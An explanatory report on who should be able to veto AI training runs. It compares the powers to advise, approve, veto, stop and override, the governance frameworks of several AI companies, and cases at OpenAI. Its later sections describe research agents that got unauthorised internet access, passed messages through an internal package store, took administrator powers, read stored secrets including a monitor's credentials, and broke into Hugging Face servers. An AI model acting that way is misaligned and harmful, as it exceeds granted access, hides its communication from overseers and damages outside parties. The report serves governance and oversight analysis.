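# Who should hold veto authority over AI training runs: capability experts or safety specialists?

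## What is a veto over a training run, and who could hold it?

A training run is one continuous effort to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, can spend months on a single run. A veto over a training run is the power to block one that other people want to start or continue. The holder can refuse a run but cannot order a different one in its place.

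Proposals differ on who should hold the veto. Capability experts, such as a company's head of pretraining, work mainly on making models more capable. Safety specialists work mainly on finding, measuring or reducing the dangers of models. A chief executive, a board or a government agency could also hold the veto.

### How a run proceeds, and why an unreleased model can do harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The training software gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs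 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. Developers then refine it, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A long stretch of reinforcement learning is itself a training run.

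During a training run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI training, points out that a months-long run produces many of them. Testers can examine a checkpoint long before the run ends. A checkpoint is also a working model, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

The evaluation group METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that powerful AI, unlike most products, can be dangerous before release. A car or a toy mainly endangers the people who buy it, so most product testing happens just before sale. METR describes three dangers that arise earlier with AI: outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse a model that the public does not know about, and the model may pursue goals nobody gave it, possibly during training.

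The last of these has the most direct evidence behind it, though it sounds the most speculative. Developers now train many models as agents, giving them tools such as a web browser or a computer for running code, and letting them pursue a goal with little supervision. These agents act on real machines while still in training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in May and June 2026 it began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents in those runs found ways onto the internet that engineers had not opened to them. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, one of the resulting models, which no member of the public had ever used, was the main driver of a break-in at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

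Unreleased models may also run with weaker protections than released ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) offered this as a guess, since outsiders could see so little of what companies did internally, but it was true in the July case. OpenAI had not applied its public products' safeguards to the test, and it later found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, so the period of exposure is not short.

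### The points at which someone could say no

The earliest point for a veto is the start of the run. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The company wanted time to better secure the weights and improve alignment, meaning how closely the model behaves as its developers intend.

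The next decision comes when a company wants to continue with more computing power or a longer run than before. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scale, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A third opportunity comes at each checkpoint, when someone can ask whether the current model is safe to train further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out such a scheme for a hypothetical US government project. Formal reviews take place before pretraining and again between pretraining and later refinement. Another review comes before anyone uses the model inside the project, and reviewers could allow that use for some purposes and refuse it for others. The model is then reviewed again each time before it gets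 access to more systems, data or computing power.

Release is the last point and gets the most public attention. A company can withdraw a model after release if it serves the model from its own computers, but not if it has published the weights.

A refusal is more useful the earlier it comes. METR notes that a company can end the dangers of public access by withdrawing it, and the same goes for internal use. Training is harder to undo, because the weights remain after the run stops and can still be stolen. Someone who may object only at release has no say over theft, internal misuse or an escape from a test environment in the months before.

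### Five powers that are easy to confuse

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that in frontier AI the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are in different hands, with no structure connecting them. They want companies to state who can stop a run, and naming someone who can only recommend stopping or ask for a delay would not satisfy them.

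Advising is the weakest power. An outside evaluator working at the company can tell the chief executive that a run looks unsafe, but the chief executive can listen and still start the run as planned.

The power to approve is stronger, because work may not begin until a named person or body has agreed. In the scheme Hastings-Woodhouse describes, a model passes each review only if a supermajority of the project's board votes for it.

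A veto is the power to block what others want to do. Before a rocket launch, a controller asks each station in turn, and a single "no-go" keeps the rocket on the pad. The objector does not have to persuade anyone, but has no power to launch a different rocket instead.

Stop-work authority lets a person halt work already under way without asking permission. Hastings-Woodhouse would give it even to junior technical staff, who may be the first to notice that something is wrong, and would then require agreement from increasingly senior staff the longer the pause lasts. Stopping a run is technically simple, and in practice the delay comes from collecting permissions.

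An override is the power to set aside someone else's veto or stop. Suppose a safety lead halts a run at noon, and the chief executive hears both sides and restarts it by three. If the chief executive can do this without leaving a record or giving a reason, the safety lead has little more than an adviser's power. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that companies record the name of anyone who overrides a warning and publish a map of who can override whom.

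A company can give these powers to different people, and the power to stop a run need not include the power to restart it. After the July break-in, OpenAI announced that it was writing clearer rules for stopping and restarting runs.

### What happens when nobody is sure

An approval right and a veto give the same result when everyone has a firm opinion and voices it. They differ when people are undecided, away or silent, because a run that needs approval then can't go ahead, while a run that is only subject to a veto can.

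Suppose a committee of nine has to decide on a training run. Five members are in favour, one is against, and three have not been able to make sense of the test results. With the same opinions, the run does not start if it needs six votes to begin, but it goes ahead if six votes are needed to stop it.

OpenAI's alarm procedure is an example. Software monitors models during training and testing, and calls in the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. According to OpenAI, those teams should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas the activity would continue if the teams first had to show that the alert was genuine.

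Confusion can last much longer than that. An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, but the company did not understand what they meant until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies ought to measure this kind of gap, which here was about two months. This is one case at one company, so it is weak evidence of how long such gaps usually last. But it does show that a run allowed to continue "unless someone says no" can go on for weeks while the people who might object are still working out what they have seen.

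Defaulting to "no" also has a drawback. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the board approve a stage only if there is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its setting. But Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges in the same report that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and concludes that pauses are likely. Some of the paused runs would have been harmless. A default of "no" therefore stops more safe runs than a default of "yes", but lets fewer dangerous ones proceed. The default also determines who has to do the persuading, which may matter as much as who formally holds the veto.

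### The candidates, and three grounds for choosing among them

Research leads plan and supervise the runs, and know best what each one involves. Safety teams test the checkpoints and study how models go wrong. A company can also give the veto to a designated officer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a narrower post, a senior staff member who carries out pause requests and keeps away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue and everything else the company does, could keep the veto.

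A committee of the board or of managers could also hold the veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety rules, gave one company 90% for having a management risk committee and 0% on naming the individuals who own each risk. The committee's four members were the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, and none of those titles suggests that its holder trains models.

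Last, someone outside the company could hold the veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path in which companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need a regulator's approval for particular runs. Rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already need such approval.

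Arguments for one candidate over another rest on three grounds. Competence is the ability to judge correctly how dangerous this run is. Role means holding the post whose duties include the decision, and answering for it afterwards. Independence is freedom from those who want the work to proceed, and it can be judged by asking who appoints, pays, briefs and can dismiss the person deciding. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask more bluntly of any outside supervisor who can fire them and who pays their pension. Briefing is easy to overlook, but a person whom nobody can dismiss may still have little more than a formal right to decide if they hear about the run only from the team that wants it.

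An invented case shows how competence, role and independence can each belong to a different person. A company plans a month of reinforcement learning with ten times the computing power of its last run. In a small trial, the model has twice deleted its own activity logs. The head of reinforcement learning has the competence to judge the problem. She has seen similar behavior before and could tell in an afternoon whether it was a software fault or concealment. But she works for an executive who has promised customers the new model by spring, and the company's rules give her no part in the go/no-go decision. The training safety officer has the role, because the approval form needs his signature, but he is a lawyer who cannot read the logs, and the same executive appointed him. A retired judge on an advisory panel funded by a charitable foundation has independence, because nobody at the company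 can remove her, but she has no vote on the run and has never seen a training log.

Giving the veto to someone else does not solve the problem by itself. The head of reinforcement learning would have the expertise to use it but would still report to the same impatient executive. A judge would need someone to read the training logs for her, and the people best qualified to do so are company employees.

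The two groups of specialists also overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dates his work on the risks of AI to 2016, before either model existed. Many safety researchers have built models, and some capability researchers hold safety posts. People in both groups worry about the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed, though he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent.

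People also move between the two groups. As part of the delay it announced in November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of trained models) to alignment and other safety work, Rojas reported. If people are classified by their main work, those who had been making models more capable became safety specialists on the day they moved. A rule that reserved the veto for safety specialists would have made them eligible immediately, although their knowledge and employer had not changed.

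## Who can stop a training run at the leading AI companies?

The leading AI companies write and publish their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release, and they can change those rules. At most of the companies, senior managers make the final decision, while capability experts and safety specialists provide evidence and advice. Many of the rules concern release and are much less useful for stopping a training run already under way.

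### OpenAI: a committee recommends and the chief executive decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical work, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself.

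The framework sets two levels for each ability, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model could create an unprecedented route to severe harm. In hacking, for instance, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

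Staff first test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study, such as tests by outside experts. A Safeguards Report then describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group judges whether the protections are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

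The group has no veto. Under Appendix B of the framework, leadership can decide without it, and the group cannot "filibuster", meaning hold up a decision by failing to finish its work. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them. A member who argues against a run may therefore depend on the person who wanted it for reappointment. This gives the group little formal independence, though it isn't evidence that members hold back.

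The group still has some influence. It approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework, and can consult independent experts. Employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation unless the material is highly sensitive, so they could find out if the chief executive rejected its advice.

The board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The framework includes a commitment to give the committee "visibility into processes", but does not require management to notify it before a run begins. If the board learns of a run two months after it starts, it can still stop the run, but checkpoints of the model will already exist.

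The committee's authority was strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under those agreements the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee at the time, was to sit on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, but not on the board of the company that sells the products. This gives the committee more distance from the business than the Safety Advisory Group has. However, the halt described in the agreements applies to release, so the full board's general right to reverse a decision is a surer way to stop a run still in training.

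### How far OpenAI's rules reach into training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies mainly to deployments, including some internal ones. For example, it covers an agent that only employees use if the agent represents a substantial increase in capability. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will test a checkpoint during development. The framework does not require a go/no-go decision before each large training run.

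OpenAI's requirements during training depend on the model's capability level. For a model at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, mainly to prevent theft, but requires safeguards against misuse only before outside deployment. If the model has High hacking ability, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

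OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical capability level, whether or not it plans to release them. The April 2025 text did not yet specify those safeguards, and the rule is to halt further development until OpenAI specifies them. One trigger for the Critical level is a model that can do the work of a superhuman research scientist. Another is AI that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

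On paper, the Critical rule is the document's strongest rule about training, because it applies even if nobody objects. But it applies only once a model is found to be at the Critical level. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether it is, and sends its recommendations to the chief executive, who makes the final decision. The automatic halt therefore depends on the judgement of the same people who would otherwise have to order one.

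OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The framework does not require a board vote for this change.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to rewrite the framework, so the division of powers in the April 2025 text may not last. Under that text, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed rewrite and leadership decides, as with any other decision.

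Also in August 2026, OpenAI described a rule that staff should pause a flagged activity unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes. The rule applies to runs under way and gives both capability experts and safety specialists well below the chief executive a power that Appendix B does not mention. They can use it only after monitoring software raises an alert, so a researcher who thinks the next run is a bad idea cannot use it to stop that run from starting. Leadership also keeps the final say on risk.

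### Anthropic: two people decide together

Anthropic names a second person alongside its chief executive. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the capabilities and behavior of the company's models, their safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk.

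Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the board.

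Besides signing the report, the officer is responsible for approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure safety work has enough resources, handling reports of violations, and interpreting the policy in doubtful cases. If the power to approve decisions amounts to a veto, it is the clearest example among the leading companies of a veto attached to a post.

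That depends on what happens when the two disagree. The natural reading of the policy is that both must approve a run, so either can block it, but the policy has no procedure for a split. It doesn't send the dispute to the board or require work to wait until the dispute is resolved. It also doesn't say who appoints the officer or who can remove them. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to approve a run, the refusal could delay the run by only a few days. If only the board can replace the officer, the chief executive has to take the refusal seriously.

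Because the officer might be at fault, the policy lets staff report violations to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer's own conduct must also reach a board member. These arrangements protect people who report on the officer, but do not protect an officer who refuses approval.

### Who has held the officer's post

Anthropic has given the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to people who built its models, although it sounds like a job for a safety specialist. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. He was an author of the 2020 research on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as their size, training data and computing power increase. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder, who was then chief technology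 officer. Version 3.4 of the policy sets out the duties of the post but does not name its holder.

Anthropic appointed an officer who had helped work out why larger models perform better. Such an officer can follow an argument about a training run unaided, and staff will find it hard to dismiss the officer's objections as ignorance. But a co-founder and senior research leader also has an interest in the company's progress, so Anthropic gave up much of the independence that a separate post might have provided.

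### What the Risk Reports miss

A ten-week training run can start after one Risk Report and finish before the next, which weakens the connection between the reports and any particular run. Each report covers the models Anthropic has released by a set date and internal models that pose significantly more risk from misbehaviour or automated research than earlier ones. These internal models include any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A report need not cover a model that exists only as training checkpoints.

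Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. The 30 days begin with a finding about a model already in internal use, after its training has started. In the next Risk Report, the company must then review how it decided to use such models internally and whether the decision still seems reasonable, so managers answer for their choices only after making them.

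Anthropic may well have other gates. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has one section on a review process before internal deployment and another in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misbehaviour risks. The officer's duty to approve relevant development decisions could also cover the start of a run, but the policy does not define which decisions are relevant, so whether the officer must be asked before pretraining is open to interpretation.

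In a full external review, outside reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The policy requires a full review when a report covers models past the threshold for automated research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report is that heavily redacted. Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review of all or part of a report whenever the Trust requests one.

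METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what an informed adviser can do without a vote. METR drew on a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that view on November 5, nearly four months after July 15, so the review is a valuable check on Anthropic's reasoning but could not have stopped a run in July.

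### From a fixed pause rule to judgement

Earlier versions of the policy relied less on the judgment of the people applying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready, the company had to stop until they were. The chief executive and the officer still had to judge whether the model had reached the threshold, but the policy fixed the consequence in advance.

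Anthropic had already introduced some discretion in October 2024, when it dropped its reliance on tests specified in advance and asked staff to make an overall case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious. A reader who replied to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong objected that the commitment now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". Both points have merit. A bad test is a poor guide to danger, but a company under pressure can argue its way around a judgement more easily than a numerical threshold.

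Version 3.0, of February 2026, went much further by making the duty to delay depend on what rivals do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and declined to commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

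Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model (roughly, one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then at least match their protections, and delay until it does.

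The policy imposes no delay in the intermediate case, a close race against a less careful rival. Yet a close race is when a chief executive will be most tempted to go ahead, and when somebody else's veto would matter most. The company remains free to stop, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in an April clarification. In November it used that freedom and paused the general release of new advanced models to improve safety (Eadicicco, 2026). But this freedom gives an objector much less to rely on than a duty to pause would.

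This arrangement soon applied to the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if, among other things, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applied the July policy, still the latest version, to METR's findings and concluded on November 6 that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document from the day before had placed Anthropic's newest released model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a trend and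 the other a single model. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige anyone to stop a run under version 3.4, whereas under version 2.2 the dispute would have been about whether the required protections were ready.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of most decisions after management has made them, but both must approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal-risk argument holds that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. Anthropic's rule is stricter here than OpenAI's because it requires approval from people outside management when competitors' models are a major reason for going ahead.

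Someone still has to decide whether the argument plays a "major" role. The officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so the officer may decide whether their own decision needs approval from above. A report that mentions rivals only briefly and rests its conclusion on other grounds might never go to a vote.

The Trust also has power over Anthropic's board. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. Determined trustees could eventually install a board willing to replace a reckless chief executive, but that would take far longer than most decisions about a run allow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.

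As a counterweight to the Trust, the founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership gives this view some support. The filing lists AI safety among the trustees' fields, alongside national security, public policy and social enterprise, and Anthropic has announced that one recent appointee is Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.

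Trustees like these are independent but need others to explain a training run to them, and under the policy Anthropic does this through regular briefings. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the right to request an external review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. Such a review gives the trustees a second source of information, which may help them more in a dispute than another vote would.

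The Trust has less control over the rules. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the rules between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, but anyone relying on a particular clause to stop a training run would have had to check that each new version kept it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

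The other companies' 2025 frameworks said less about who decides. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned the approval of plans for dangerous models to company councils. One was the AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, so here too a builder of the technology held a safety post. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The September 2025 edition extended pre-release reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Both kinds of review happen after much of the training is over.

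Meta's framework of February 2025 said the company would stop developing a model if it could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the danger. Research and product teams and other reviewers assessed the remaining risk. A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more testing or required more protection. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, gave the final decision on deployment to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. Neither framework named a person who could invoke these promises against the wishes of the research leadership.

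xAI's framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners", staff responsible for reducing particular dangers. It also raised the possibility of temporarily shutting down a system in an emergency, without identifying who would give the order. Companies revise these documents often, and later editions may divide the powers differently.

| Company and edition | Who assesses and advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Does the rule cover training? |
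|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, with later additions | Testing staff; the Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | Chief executive or delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt releases | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until safeguards exist; 30-minute rule for alerts |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts; outside reviewers whom the Trust approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | No procedure set out | Yes, through periodic reports, not before each run |
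| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Internal safety staff | Company councils | No procedure set out | Mainly release and some internal use |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, other reviewers | A leadership team | No procedure set out | Development stops if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who test the model and recommend | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | No procedure set out | A promise to pause if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk |
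| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Nobody named for training runs | No procedure set out | Mainly models in use |

### How outside graders scored the rules

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, each against the same 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

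Total scores for the twelve frameworks ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practices already present across the twelve, so companies could improve considerably by copying competitors. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a stated capability level at which the company would pause development. The researchers also found it unclear who made the final decision and who held a veto.

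These grades assess written frameworks, and a company with a vague framework may have a chief scientist whom nobody dares to overrule. Written rules still matter, because a researcher who wants to stop a run overnight needs to know whom to call and whether that person's veto will hold until the board can meet. Some grades also go out of date sooner than others. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was already in force when the study appeared, while Anthropic replaced its own two months later.

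## What happened when these powers were tested?

The earliest known tests of these powers came between 2022 and 2024. All involved OpenAI and concerned releasing models to users, not training them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training, and in November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run.

### Three early cases at OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful new models before the public could use them. In late 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some results had come from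 an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that OpenAI's directors heard about the tests from an employee rather than from Altman. No serious harm to users in India came to light. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board did nothing to stop the wider launch once it knew, so Microsoft faced no visible consequences for skipping the approval.

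The next dispute was about whether the joint board had to review a model at all. In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered the board's review unnecessary for this model. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. The exchange was in the file that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, gave to the directors who dismissed Altman that month. Altman returned within days. OpenAI later published a law firm's finding that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

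Whatever Altman had understood from the lawyers, the episode shows a weakness in any approval right. Someone has to decide which models need approval, and if that person also wants to launch a model, the approving body may never hear about it.

OpenAI did test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before launching it in May 2024, but the Washington Post reported that July that the company had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Employees received invitations to the launch party before the testers had finished. One person told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". A member of the testing team said that the week had been enough to complete the tests but was not a good way to do them. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The testers could have reported a danger,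 but with a week to look and the date fixed, they had little chance of finding a subtle one.

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

By 2026, the danger was coming from inside OpenAI. Its staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

The first was in late May, when an internal team noticed agents in training leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents from its internal research model, which led the break-in, had trained while the message board and internet access existed. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behavior. A halt in late May might therefore have changed the model itself, not just delayed a test of it.

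The second warning led to an actual decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network on June 27. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents had turned Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, into a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff knew this and advised that the test did not need to stop. People close to the systems misjudged the evidence, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an executive overruled anyone.

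The third came a week later, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had gained administrator powers over it. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The responders of June 27 had found the message board, but the leaders of this response either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7. By the next day agents were on the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has not named the person who allowed the tests to restart.

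OpenAI was late to learn of its own part in the break-in. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and OpenAI contacted it on July 17 as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led to an investigation that connected that activity to the attack.

Even then, responders didn't begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs until 17:37 UTC on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm, and took control of one of the underlying machines. Responders must have spent some of the delay working out what the alert meant. But OpenAI has since started building a tool that can find and halt tests across the company, which suggests that responders had no fast way to do so in July. By July 23, staff had reported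 that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another checkpoint from the family still in use.

Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to investigate independently, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI limited them to the events of July 7 to 13. Some 700 agents joined the attack in that period, but it leaves out the team that noticed the agents in May and the staff who let the test continue in June. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have brought a faster response.

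Many people who might have objected could not see what was happening. The Decoder cites a Reuters report, based on four people familiar with OpenAI's training, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. METR's October 2026 review found that some of OpenAI's training runs were also unmonitored when its testing began, and people can veto only what they can see. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

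### OpenAI stops training

After the discovery, OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed them one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

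A second alarm followed in August over Astra, OpenAI's next major release, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and the opinions of experts.

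To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but any training that met them could continue. The written rule described earlier requires development to halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards. In practice, OpenAI wrote the safeguards while parts of the work went on, and halted only the work that fell short of them.

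On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI's explanations of the pause are not fully consistent. At a briefing in August, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Altman had already linked a pause in training to the breach, and two weeks after the briefing OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to harden its systems. Both the break-in and Astra's test results probably contributed. The difference matters for judging the people in charge, because the break-in had already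 harmed another company, while the test results were a forecast.

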